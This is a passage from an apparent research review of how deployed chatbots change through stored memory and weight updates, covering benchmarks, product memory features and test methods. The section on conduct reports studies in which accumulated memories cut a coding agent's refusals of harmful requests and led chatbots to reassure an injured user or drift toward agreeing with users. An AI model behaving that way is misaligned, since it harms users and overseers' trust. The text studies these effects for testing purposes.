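Each system with memory went through every task five times, except Codex, which mostly had one run. The copy without memory had only one run per task. The paper justifies this by saying that order makes no difference to a system that forgets. That is true, but the copy's answers still vary by chance. In the task-by-task results, the gain has the same standard error as the score, so the calculation treats the score of the copy without memory as exact, and the intervals are too narrow.

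On the bug-fixing task, subtracting the published gains from the scores shows that GPT-5.4 without memory got 8.1 points in the Mem0 system and 10.0 in ACE. Some of that difference may come from the software around the model and some from luck. But the largest gain any system made on this task was 3.0 points, so a lucky or unlucky baseline could change the ranking.

Memory can add to the noise because a chance event early in a run affects what the system stores and therefore how it handles later tasks. When Ye and colleagues added memory to their web-browsing agent, results varied more between repeated runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance with three runs, and it became a loss of 4.5 points when they shuffled the tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compared methods on the same five learning episodes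 in three different orders, and a different method performed best in each order. *Continual Learning Bench* reduces the effect of order by shuffling the problems within each stage where the task allows it, but it keeps the stages in order.

Even a reliable gain doesn't show what produced it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests adding two systems for comparison. One keeps its full history, to test whether a memory method does more than supply extra text. The other looks things up in a fixed set of documents, to test whether accumulating experience adds anything. The benchmark includes the full-history system but not the fixed-document one.

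The sequences are also short. They contain 12 to 120 problems, while a chatbot in regular use may handle thousands. A full history that helps over 40 questions might become too long to use well. Asawa raised this possibility himself, and the benchmark can't yet be used to test it. None of the twelve systems updates its weights, so the results don't show whether updating them would work better.

The models came out between December 2025 and April 2026. Li and colleagues tested newer ones in October. In their games, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and improved by 23.0 points from early attempts to late ones. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but improved more, by 25.2 points. They did not test these two models without memory, but Kimi K3 and Opus 5 showed no real improvement without it (0.3 and −5.1 points), so the newer models' progress probably came from experience.

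Finally, all six tasks measure how well the work is done, and none measures conduct. The same subtraction would work for conduct. If a chatbot with six weeks of memories abandons a correct answer under pressure 30% of the time, and a copy without them does so 18% of the time, its experience has raised the rate by 12 percentage points. Normalised gain is harder to apply, because a habit such as bluntness or caution has no agreed maximum. Asawa also said that adaptation to individual users is very hard to score automatically, partly because language models are poor at simulating users.

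## Change carried between sessions by stored memory

In *Continual Learning Bench*, some of the largest gains came from systems that kept everything in one long context. A chatbot that someone uses for months can't rely on this. What it learns in one chat has to reach later chats through stored memory, and can be lost at several points in that process.

### From a remark to a later answer

Suppose a user asks about insurance in March and mentions that she has sold her car. In June she opens a new chat and asks for ideas for a weekend in the Lake District. If the memory works, the chatbot suggests places she can reach by train.

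The system first has to select the remark as worth keeping, although she never asked it to remember anything. ChatGPT's original memory feature, from April 2024, might well have missed it, because OpenAI says in its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, that the feature relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) describe a more basic difficulty in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. A memory system must decide what to keep before anyone has asked the questions that will require it. In March, the sale seems to matter only for the insurance.

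The system then writes a note, and the wording affects how useful it is later. "Has no car" would help in June, but the equally true "asked about cancelling car insurance" probably wouldn't. Later the system may consolidate its notes by merging, updating or shortening them. If she buys another car in May, the system should replace the old note, but it may keep the outdated one or shorten its notes so much that they no longer mention the car. Lita's consolidation step, as described earlier, never ran.

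In June, the software has to retrieve the note in response to a question that mentions neither cars nor driving. It may retrieve notes about earlier holidays instead because they look more relevant. The note must then enter the context. Some systems insert it automatically, while others add notes only when the model uses a search tool. Finally, the model has to use what it reads. It could still recommend a pub at the end of a mountain road with "has no car" in its context.

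A user who gets a driving itinerary can't tell which of these steps failed. Zhu and colleagues narrow it down by asking the same questions under three arrangements. Let A be the system's accuracy with its own notes and its own retrieval. For B, the tester keeps the system's notes but makes retrieval perfect, so the relevant ones always reach the model. For C, she bypasses the notes and supplies the relevant passages from the original conversations. Then

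retrieval error = B − A

writing error = C − B

use error = 1 − C

If A is 55%, B is 70% and C is 95%, retrieval accounts for 15 points of error, writing for 25 and use for 5. Improving the notes would therefore help most. Writing error includes anything lost in consolidation. Zhu and colleagues treat these figures as a guide to the likely fault, not an exact division of causes.

AgingBench applies this approach by simulating long use of ten memory systems. In the main experiments, each system went through 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all, and answered test questions at ten points between the 8th and 50th sessions. The table gives results for five systems, all using GPT-6 Luna.

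| Memory system | Facts missing from the store at the end | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (keeps the raw conversations and looks up passages) | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Self-managed (the model keeps its own notes) | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Consolidating (repeatedly condenses its memory) | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| MemoryOS (extracts items and looks them up) | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
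| SimpleMem (extracts items and looks them up) | 0% | 11 points | 9% |

Naive RAG kept everything in its store, but its answers got much worse as similar material accumulated. The drop was 37 points with both the stronger model and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, because even a better model can't use a passage that isn't retrieved. The choice of model matters more when the model writes the notes. Self-managed memory lost 76% of its facts with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 9% with the stronger model.

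Many of these failures would be hard for a user to notice. As Naive RAG got worse, it seldom answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave a value that belonged to somebody else. The test called for a bare value, which discouraged "I don't know" answers, so a chatbot in ordinary use might give them more often.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe rather different memory stores in their help pages. The main page for ChatGPT is OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and for Claude it is Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google covers Gemini in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and in a separate page on Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on a user's other Google apps. Some features depend on the user's plan and country.

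| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can draw on | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Notes arranged by topic; past chats, on paid plans | Saved info, past chats, connected apps such as Gmail and YouTube |
| What triggers writing | A request from the user, ChatGPT's own choice, or a background process | A request from the user or Claude's own choice, during the chat | For saved info, the user's own entry or request |
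| What the user can inspect | Saved memories, a summary, and sources under some replies | Every topic, and links to past chats that Claude cites | Saved info, past chats, and a label under some replies |
| How to delete something | Delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other copies | Delete the topic, or reset the whole memory | Delete the saved info; for other details, delete the chats and disconnect the app that holds them |

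ChatGPT has a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that goes through many past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. It also updates notes as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one. Claude used to summarise conversations every 24 hours but now saves topics as the user talks. Google describes the sources that Personal Intelligence uses but not in what form Gemini stores what it learns from past chats. Gemini's use of past chats was on by default when Google launched it in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

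These differences affect what a tester can conclude. Anthropic tells users that they can see everything Claude remembers. OpenAI warns that neither ChatGPT's memory summary nor its list of sources is complete, so a detail's absence from both doesn't show that ChatGPT has forgotten it. Google warns that Gemini may occasionally show the "Your saved info" label by mistake. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or politics, so a tester who mentions an illness and later finds no note of it can't tell from this whether the memory works.

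Deletion is also easy to get wrong. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude can leave behind a note made from it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the chatbot less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't delete the source. Deleting an email or photo from an app connected to Gemini may take days to have any effect in Gemini.

Help pages can be out of date, so a tester should check the settings in her own account on the day of the test. According to Google's help page, saved info does not apply to spoken conversations in Gemini Live, but Android Authority reports that Live has since started using memories of past chats.

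### Recall and changed behaviour

A correct answer to "do I own a car?" shows that a chatbot can recall the fact, but not that it will use the fact when planning the user's travel. The best-known memory benchmarks mostly test recall. LoCoMo (2024) uses questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. LongMemEval (2024) does the same with chats between a user and an assistant, and includes facts that change and questions the chats don't answer. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes such benchmarks as testing whether a system can recover a fact from earlier in a long interaction.

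OpenAI tests ChatGPT's recall separately from its behaviour. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's scores for the 2026 system as 82.8% for recalling facts, up from 67.9% in 2025, and 71.3% for following preferences, up from 55.3%. The tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap between the two scores isn't a direct measure of how often ChatGPT remembers a preference and then ignores it.

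AgingBench gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same remembered details with both direct questions and tasks that depend on a detail without naming it, such as drafting an email to "my gym". The memory systems that Zhu and colleagues tested were less accurate on the tasks than on the questions. Systems that search their stored memory often failed to find the detail, because an indirect request gave them little to search for. Systems that kept their whole memory in the context more often had the detail but did not use it in the reply. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information.

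A rising task score can also be misleading. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight memory methods with two models whose weights stayed fixed. Their evaluation, SeqMem-Eval, measures success on tasks as they arrive, success on a separate set of tasks that never enters the memory, how later notes affect earlier tasks, forgetting, and cost.

Memory often did little to improve scores on separate tasks. On APIBench, a set of tasks about calling other software, a memory method called G-Memory raised the small model Qwen3-8B's success rate from 64.5% to 80.8% on the tasks it worked through. On separate tasks, the model scored 67.5% with G-Memory and 67.8% with no memory. Another method, ExpeL-MT, raised the same model's score from 68.6% to 80.2% on the mathematics problems it worked through, but on separate problems the model scored 67.5% with or without memory.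 ExpeL-MT allows several attempts at each problem. A version limited to one attempt reached 73.4%, so more than half of the 11.6-point gain seems to have come from the extra attempts.

All four memory methods that Dong and colleagues tested did worse than no memory on the separate set of household tasks in a text-based world. The published percentages suggest that this set had only 24 tasks, so each task was worth about four percentage points and the differences may be due to chance.

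To see what happens to old tasks, Dong and colleagues return to each one after t more updates to the memory:

backward transfer = average of (score after t more updates − score when first met)

forgetting = average of (best score at any point so far − score after t more updates)

Suppose the system solves five of ten tasks at first, and later solves three of those five and two others. Its backward transfer is zero, and its overall score is unchanged. Its forgetting is 20%, because two of the ten tasks went from solved to unsolved.

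Backward transfer was often positive after a few updates but didn't reliably grow with more. Even when the system retried a task immediately after storing its experience of that task, the improvement was often below five percentage points. Forgetting generally increased with the number of updates, though some of this could be an artefact of the measure. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time at random and its memory never changes, its expected forgetting is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% with one earlier test and one later one. With five earlier tests it is about 30%, because the model is more likely to have answered correctly at least once before the later test. Running the same tests with an unchanging store would show how much of the measured forgetting is real.

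Their measure of decline during a run has a similar weakness. A method called AWM ended the household tasks with a running average of 51.4%, 48.6 points below its peak. The peak must have been 100%, which is possible only while every task so far has succeeded. Dong and colleagues interpret the fall as severe degradation, but it could also have happened because the run began with easy tasks, as in the web-browsing sets described earlier. Their table of these declines omits the model without memory, whose results would help show which explanation is right.

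Memory also makes a chatbot more expensive to run. Simple retrieval methods used more than four times as many tokens as the model alone, and one elaborate method used 36 times as many but scored about the same as far cheaper methods.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

*Learning on the Job*, from July 2026, tests whether a chatbot can learn from the kind of feedback a business already collects. Tablan and colleagues used 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of the τ-bench benchmark. In each task, the chatbot talks to a customer played by another language model and changes records in a bank's database. The task succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The chatbot has to find the bank's rules among about 700 policy documents.

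Each version of the system attempted every task four times. The baseline could search the documents but kept nothing from earlier attempts. The other two versions started with an empty store and wrote notes after each conversation, with the model's weights unchanged. One received only a success or failure signal, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. The other also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The notes were rules about what to do in a given situation.

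| Model and memory | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large, verdicts only | 10.3% | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet 5's store | 28.9% | 51 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 0.83 |
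| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's store | 31.4% | 46 | – |

Verdicts raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times its baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The baseline was very low, so the gain from verdicts was only 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2). Corrections raised Sonnet 5's success rate to 1.6 times its baseline. Tablan and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 5 with verdicts alone, because of the cost.

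The results from each round show the learning more directly. In the first round, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections, differences small enough to be chance. By the fourth round, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections. The benchmark's strictest measure does not reflect this improvement because it counts only tasks solved on all four attempts. All three versions scored 3.1% on it, since a store that starts empty can't help with the first attempt.

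The hold rate is the probability that a system solves a task again on the next attempt after solving it once:

hold rate = successes followed by another success / successes followed by another attempt

The hold rate is how often a system that has solved a task solves it again on its next attempt. If a system fails a task, solves it twice and then fails again, its hold rate is 0.50, because only one of the two successes was followed by another. A system without memory also repeats some successes, since it tends to pass the same easy tasks each time. Sonnet 5's hold rate was 0.70 without memory and 0.83 with it, so only the increase is evidence that memory helped it retain solutions.

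With Mistral Large, the hold rate was lower for corrections than for verdicts. The version with corrections may have slipped more often because it was attempting harder tasks, not because its notes were worse. It solved 32 tasks, 22 of which the baseline never solved. The version with verdicts solved 16, including 5 that the baseline never solved.

Tablan and colleagues then froze the stores that the two models had built from corrections and had each model read the other's. Both improved on their own baselines. Mistral Large, the weaker model, gained far more, mostly because Sonnet 5 had solved many more tasks that Mistral Large couldn't than the reverse. The borrowed notes raised each model's success rate by about 31 percentage points on tasks that it had never solved by itself but the other model had. For Sonnet 5, this figure is based on only seven tasks.

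All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the study. They have released their data and test software, so others can check the results, but they ran each version only once.

A more important limitation is that the same 97 tasks were used four times, so the store may simply have held answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, so the model still had to recognise when a rule applied. That rules out copying a fixed script. They also argue that stored answers wouldn't have helped a different model, but this is less convincing because any model that reads the answers could use them.

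Tablan and colleagues' first-round results suggest that the lessons were narrow. The chatbot attempted every task once before repeating any, so on later tasks in that round it could draw on notes from dozens of others. Even so, its first-round success rate was about the same as without memory. The researchers suggest that the tasks have little in common, and acknowledge that the study doesn't measure learning that carries over to new kinds of task. The study is good evidence that a chatbot with fixed weights can improve at problems it meets repeatedly, which is useful to a bank whose customers keep asking similar things.

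### Wiping, freezing and swapping the store

When a chatbot's behaviour changes after months of use, a tester can find out whether its stored memory is responsible by changing only that memory. Ideally, she runs each test on a separate copy of the system, so that every test starts from the same point.

| Change to the store | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe it | The old behaviour returns | The change depended on the store |
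| | The new behaviour remains | The change is somewhere else, or part of the store survived |
| Freeze it, so the system can read but not write | The behaviour stops changing, while an unfrozen copy continues | New notes were driving the change |
| | The behaviour keeps changing | Something outside the store is changing |
| Swap it into a fresh copy of the system | The copy behaves in the new way | The store is enough to produce the change |
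| | The copy behaves as it did before | The change is elsewhere, or needs something besides the store |
| Replace the system's notes with notes written for it | Both sets of notes work | The system can write useful notes and use them |
| | Only the notes written for it work | The system can use good notes but didn't write them |
| | Neither set works | The system probably isn't retrieving or using notes |

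The replacement test is the most directly relevant to self-adaptation. If a chatbot becomes blunter after a tester writes "prefers blunt answers" in its memory store, the change shows that the chatbot responds to stored notes. It has adapted by itself only if it also writes such a note during ordinary use.

Swapping stores is more informative when the tester also runs a copy of the model with its own finished store. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 17.0% while building its own notes from corrections. But the 17.0% includes the first round, when its store started empty. In the last round it solved 23 of the 97 tasks (24%), so the advantage of having the stronger model's notes may be closer to five percentage points than twelve.

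A store can also change because a different model has started managing it. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 in some runs and compared these with runs that kept the same model. Most stores that keep items for later lookup barely changed. In the worst case, a memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been condensing lost an extra 64 percentage points of its stored facts after the replacement. A developer's update can therefore damage a memory that the chatbot built itself, and restoring the old model wouldn't recover the missing notes. Saving a copy of the store before any update would let the tester see what changed.

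Users of commercial chatbots can run rough versions of these tests. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can use existing memories but never creates or updates any, so the store stays nearly fixed, although OpenAI's background process can revise notes between temporary chats. A temporary chat without personalisation shows how ChatGPT answers with no memory. Gemini can regenerate a reply without personalisation, which gives two answers to the same prompt, but the tester needs many such pairs because one is weak evidence.

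Claude users can plant or remove a note by editing individual topics in its memory. They can also export the memory and import it elsewhere, although Anthropic calls this feature experimental and the imported notes may not match the originals. Resetting Claude's memory deletes it permanently, so it is safer to export it first.

### Whether memory changes conduct

The clearest result on refusals comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a programming agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and draw up strategies from its experience. They then asked it to write harmful code, once with no memory and once with those strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests on which it produced what the attacker wanted rose from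 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent therefore often failed to cause harm even when it didn't refuse.

The model's weights were the same in both tests, and the strategies came from ordinary programming work, so the result is a good example of experience in one area changing conduct in another. But the comparison was with an empty memory, so it doesn't show which feature of the strategies mattered. Any long text about getting code to work might have made the model readier to comply. Testing the model with equally long notes from an unrelated source would help show whether the content of the strategies mattered.

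In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested how memories of past success affect a chatbot's judgement. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of earlier actions and the feedback on them. In one, the feedback favoured reassurance, and a medical chatbot comforted a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases.

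The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the result shows that such memories can mislead models, not that models would build them up in normal use. In a further experiment, closer to normal use, a chatbot based on Qwen2.5-72B accumulated its own record over 100 simulated customer conversations. Shao and colleagues report similar results but say this approach was harder to run on a scale large enough for firm statistics.

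A chatbot's behaviour can also change because its stored memory has lost information. If a user asks her chatbot to challenge her arguments and that request is lost when its memory is condensed, the chatbot may become more agreeable without having learned to flatter her. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana, who found that compressing a long context lost 60% of its facts and silently dropped instructions about how to behave.

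None of these experiments measured how readily a chatbot agrees with its user, but the same mechanism could plausibly affect it. If users respond warmly when the chatbot agrees with them, it may record in its notes that agreeing works. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a chatbot similarly learns to offer refunds that nobody requested. The stored notes may also contain the user's opinions, which makes it easier for the chatbot to echo them. A tester can compare how often the chatbot abandons correct answers under pressure with and without its memory. If it does so more often with memory, she can delete the notes about her opinions and repeat the test. A return to the lower rate would mean that the chatbot was echoing her opinions. If the rate stays high, notes about how she likes to be treated are a more likely cause.

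Tests of refusal in ChatGPT need an extra precaution. OpenAI says that turning memory off doesn't disable certain limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, so a chat without memory may not be a fully reliable control for the most dangerous requests. A tester with API access to the model should check her results there, with no memory store attached.

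## Change written into the weights after deployment

Suppose a tester wipes a chatbot's stored memory, opens a new chat, and still sees behaviour that first appeared last month. If she has ruled out new hidden instructions and the other causes described earlier, the change is probably in the weights. Unlike a saved note, a change in the weights works without being looked up, and it can also alter answers unrelated to what the model was learning.

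### Who decides what the model learns

Weights can change after release in three ways.

- Updating during use: software adjusts the weights while the model reads, or soon afterwards, by a fixed rule.
- Retraining on user data: the developer collects conversations, ratings or corrections, selects some of them, trains a new version and releases it.
- Self-directed updating: the model decides what to change, by writing its own training material or by editing its weights.

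The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) sorts tests of continual learning partly by when an update happens and whether it changes the model's parameters or the software around it. A test for self-adaptation must also establish who made the update, because retraining by a developer doesn't count.

Retraining on user data makes it hard to connect a user's experience with what she later sees. Her correction is one example among a great many, and the new version also goes to people who never made it. She may notice no change, or she may notice one caused by other people's feedback, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Training a new model each time is expensive. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes the cheaper alternative of continuing to train the existing model on new data,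 which can make it worse at tasks it had already learned.

Among widely used products, Cursor Tab comes closest to learning from live use. It updates about every two hours, though a person may approve each update. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude, as their makers describe them, keep information outside the weights. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, says that language models in general are "deployed as mostly static artifacts", which leaves room for exceptions.

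### Test-time training

In the earlier example of a model learning to multiply by 3, reading two examples had the same effect as taking one step of training on them. In test-time training, the computer actually performs that training step. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested a simple version that processes a document in chunks, usually of 128 tokens.

1. The model predicts each token in the chunk from the 2,048 tokens before the chunk and whatever it has read of the chunk so far.
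2. The software calculates the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
3. The software changes some of the weights slightly, in the direction that would have lowered this loss.
4. The model goes on to the next chunk with the new weights.

Step 3 is one step of gradient descent:

W ← W − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here W is a set of matrices in the last quarter of the model's blocks, and η is the step size. The software restores the original weights before the next document.

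The software records each loss before it updates the weights, so a lower loss means the model is predicting unseen text better. On 20 books, the loss of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 3.093 to 2.922, meaning the typical probability it gave the right token rose from about 4.5% to 5.4%. When the unmodified model could read up to 32,000 tokens at once, its loss was 3.091, barely lower than with the short window.

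To find out whether the updated weights also held facts from the document, Saka compared three conditions. In one, a frozen model answers questions with the full document in its context. In another, the frozen model sees only the end of the document, about 2,000 tokens. In the last, the model reads the whole document while its weights change, and then answers with only the end in its context. Then

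accuracy lost by shortening the text = frozen with full text − frozen with the end only

accuracy recovered by the weights = updated with the end only − frozen with the end only

In the table below, RULER and BABILong test whether a model can find and use facts planted in long texts. In the court task, the model classifies US Supreme Court cases by area of law.

| Model and task | Frozen, full text | Frozen, end only | Updated, end only |
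|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RULER (4,000 tokens) | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER (16,000 tokens) | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BABILong | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RULER (4,000 tokens) | 87% | 40% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, court cases | 65% | 40% | 40% |

The updates recovered essentially none of the lost accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B had little to gain, since it has layers that already keep a running summary of the text, and the updates lowered its loss on books by less than 1%. The smaller Qwen3-4B is stronger evidence, because its loss on books fell by 8% and it still couldn't answer questions about text outside its window. Saka's explanation is that the updates tune the model to a document's vocabulary and style without storing what it says. The result applies to models that weren't trained to use such updates. Saka cites reports that methods that include this training improve retrieval.

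This kind of test-time training fails the duration condition for self-adaptation because it restores the weights after every document. A product could skip the restoring step, but each update would then build on all the earlier ones, including any damage they had done.

### Models that write their own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, SEAL, that gives the model more control over what it learns. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit. Software then trains the model on those statements using LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added to them. Finally, the model is asked questions about the passage without being shown it again.

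A second loop around this one trains the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Software trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, and for each passage, the one whose copy improves most becomes an example for the model to imitate. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 in a round would take two to three hours if run one after another.

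The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B then answered correctly without seeing the passages, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and statements by the model before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

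Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. Restating its content helped even before the model had practised writing self-edits, and that practice added another 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points for 200 passages.

SEAL also did well on visual puzzles from an early ARC set, where the model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before the practice. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that they knew this kind of training could solve.

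The model has limited control over its own updates. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that SEAL's self-edits can only supply training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. This still counts as self-adaptation, since the software around the model is part of the system. A bigger obstacle for a chatbot is that SEAL learned to write self-edits from passages that came with questions and correct answers, whereas a user who mentions that she has moved house provides neither.

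### Catastrophic forgetting

When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages and kept the changes from each one, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that learning something new damages what a model learned before.

A model with two weights is enough to show why. Let its answer to the input (a, b) be

w₁ × a + w₂ × b

and let both weights be 1, so that it correctly answers 2 to the input (1, 1). Now train it to answer 3 to the input (1, 0). Because b is 0, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The model gets the new question right, but its answer to (1, 1) is now 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right. Training on the new example alone never finds them, because nothing in that example calls for lowering w₂.

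The usual remedy for forgetting, called replay, mixes old examples in with the new ones. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting more reliably than training on material from elsewhere. A developer can also test a new version for lost skills before releasing it, but a chatbot that updates itself during use needs this test to run automatically.

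Saka measured the damage by training Qwen3-4B on 30 facts, one after another, with 20 passes over each. Afterwards the model recalled only 23% of the facts when the questions were reworded, and its score on school-level maths problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of that fall came from the model leaving out the marker that the scoring software looks for, but a more lenient scoring method still showed a drop from 86% to 72%. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a tester who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

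Training the model to behave differently worked better. Saka's experiments used hidden rules for classifying sets of three whole numbers. Qwen3-8B classified examples with the rule in its prompt, and software then trained it to give the same answers without the rule. Saka scored the model by how often it ranked an example that fitted the rule above one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. After training, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 when it could read the rule. When software instead trained it on the text of the rule, it could recite the rule perfectly but scored 0.50 at applying it.

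A version of this behavioural training changed the maths score by no more than 1.5 points, and Saka concludes that the training objective, not the amount of weight change, determines the damage. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because it compares 30 facts in a 4-billion-parameter model with a single rule in an 8-billion-parameter one. Still, the result matters for testing a chatbot's behaviour, because a weight update could teach it to agree with its user more often without any obvious loss of skill to reveal the change.

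### Three levels of evidence

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine when a result in test-time training counts as evidence of memory. Perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. They argue that people often cite lower perplexity as evidence for the much stronger claim that a model can learn about its users. They distinguish three levels of evidence.

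| Level | What a study shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S (stream) | The model does better on the kind of text or task it has just trained on | It predicts the next chapter of a book better |
| B (bridge) | Information has entered the model's internal state, but there is no full test of later behaviour | It gives a higher probability to a fact from the text |
| D (deployment) | Something it met briefly in use changes its later behaviour, with the original text gone | It stops suggesting meat after a user once mentioned being vegetarian |

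Song and colleagues screened 41 papers and classified 24. Six were tests of assistants' memory, which set tasks at the D level but don't show that a model can do them through weight updates. The other 18 proposed or studied ways of updating a model, and none provided D-level evidence. One person did all the classifying. Several papers fell on the border between S and B, but moving them across it would not put any at D.

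SEAL is at level B. Song and colleagues list recall of new information without the context among the evidence it still lacks. This seems harsh, because Zweiger and colleagues removed the passage before asking about it. The B rating is still reasonable, since their passages were full paragraphs with questions attached, and they didn't test corrections or information that a user mentions in passing.

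### An experiment with invented access codes

To show how much the levels can differ, Song and colleagues invented facts that no model could have seen in training, such as "parvon-522" being the access code for "keldon-archive". They gave Qwen3 models of three sizes one step of LoRA training on a sentence containing a code, removed the sentence, and asked for the code. Each model got 48 direct questions, 48 reworded ones and 48 after a delay.

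| Model | Change in loss on the sentence | Change in loss on the answer | Correct answers, all three kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.151 | −0.674 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.218 | −0.529 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.966 | −0.504 | 0% |

The training had worked by the usual measure. For the smallest model, the fall of 0.674 means the typical probability of each token in the right answer almost doubled (e^0.674 ≈ 1.96). But the researchers set each model to always write its most probable token, so if the right token rose from 2% to 4% while a wrong one had 30%, the model would still write the wrong one. In several published examples, the smallest model answered "1234567890" whatever the code was.

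Direct recall succeeded in none of 48 attempts, so the rule of three puts its true rate below about 6% for this kind of training. Song and colleagues then tried more training steps on the smallest model. They used 144 unrelated questions to measure locality, the degree to which a change leaves unrelated behaviour as it was.

| Training steps | Direct recall | Recall in different words | Recall after a delay | Locality |
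|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 72.9% | 54.2% | 72.9% | 9.7% |

After 16 steps, the model could usually give the new code but got nine in ten of the unrelated questions wrong. A tester who asked only about the codes would have called this a success.

The experiment doesn't show that weight updates must have this effect. Song and colleagues used one family of fairly small models and one training method, and they reported no results for between 4 and 16 steps, where a better compromise might lie. They also trained on a single sentence, whereas SEAL got much better recall by restating a passage in several ways. They call the 16-step version a stress test and don't propose it as a practical setting.

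They also ran small tests of preferences and procedures. As before, the smallest model failed every question even though its loss fell. The failure on preferences is more informative, because the model answered about 90% of those questions correctly with the preference in its context. With a procedure in its context, it answered between 17% and 58% correctly, depending on the question, so many of those tasks may have been too hard for it.

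### What a claim of learning has to pass

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her office has moved from the third floor to the fifth. If the chatbot answers "the fifth floor" the next day, she knows only that it can answer that question. Following Song and colleagues, a claim that it learned the fact through its weights needs further tests.

| Test | What the tester does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
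| Paraphrase | Asks which lift button to press for the office | The chatbot has memorised a form of words |
| Delay | Asks again after unrelated tasks or in a later session | The learning fades, or later updates overwrite it |
| Locality | Asks unrelated questions from before the update | The update has damaged other behaviour |
| Conflict | Says the office has moved again, then asks for the floor | The chatbot gives the old answer, both answers or neither |
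| Matched memory baseline | Gives the same fact to a system that stores it as a note, then asks the same questions | A note would have worked as well or better |

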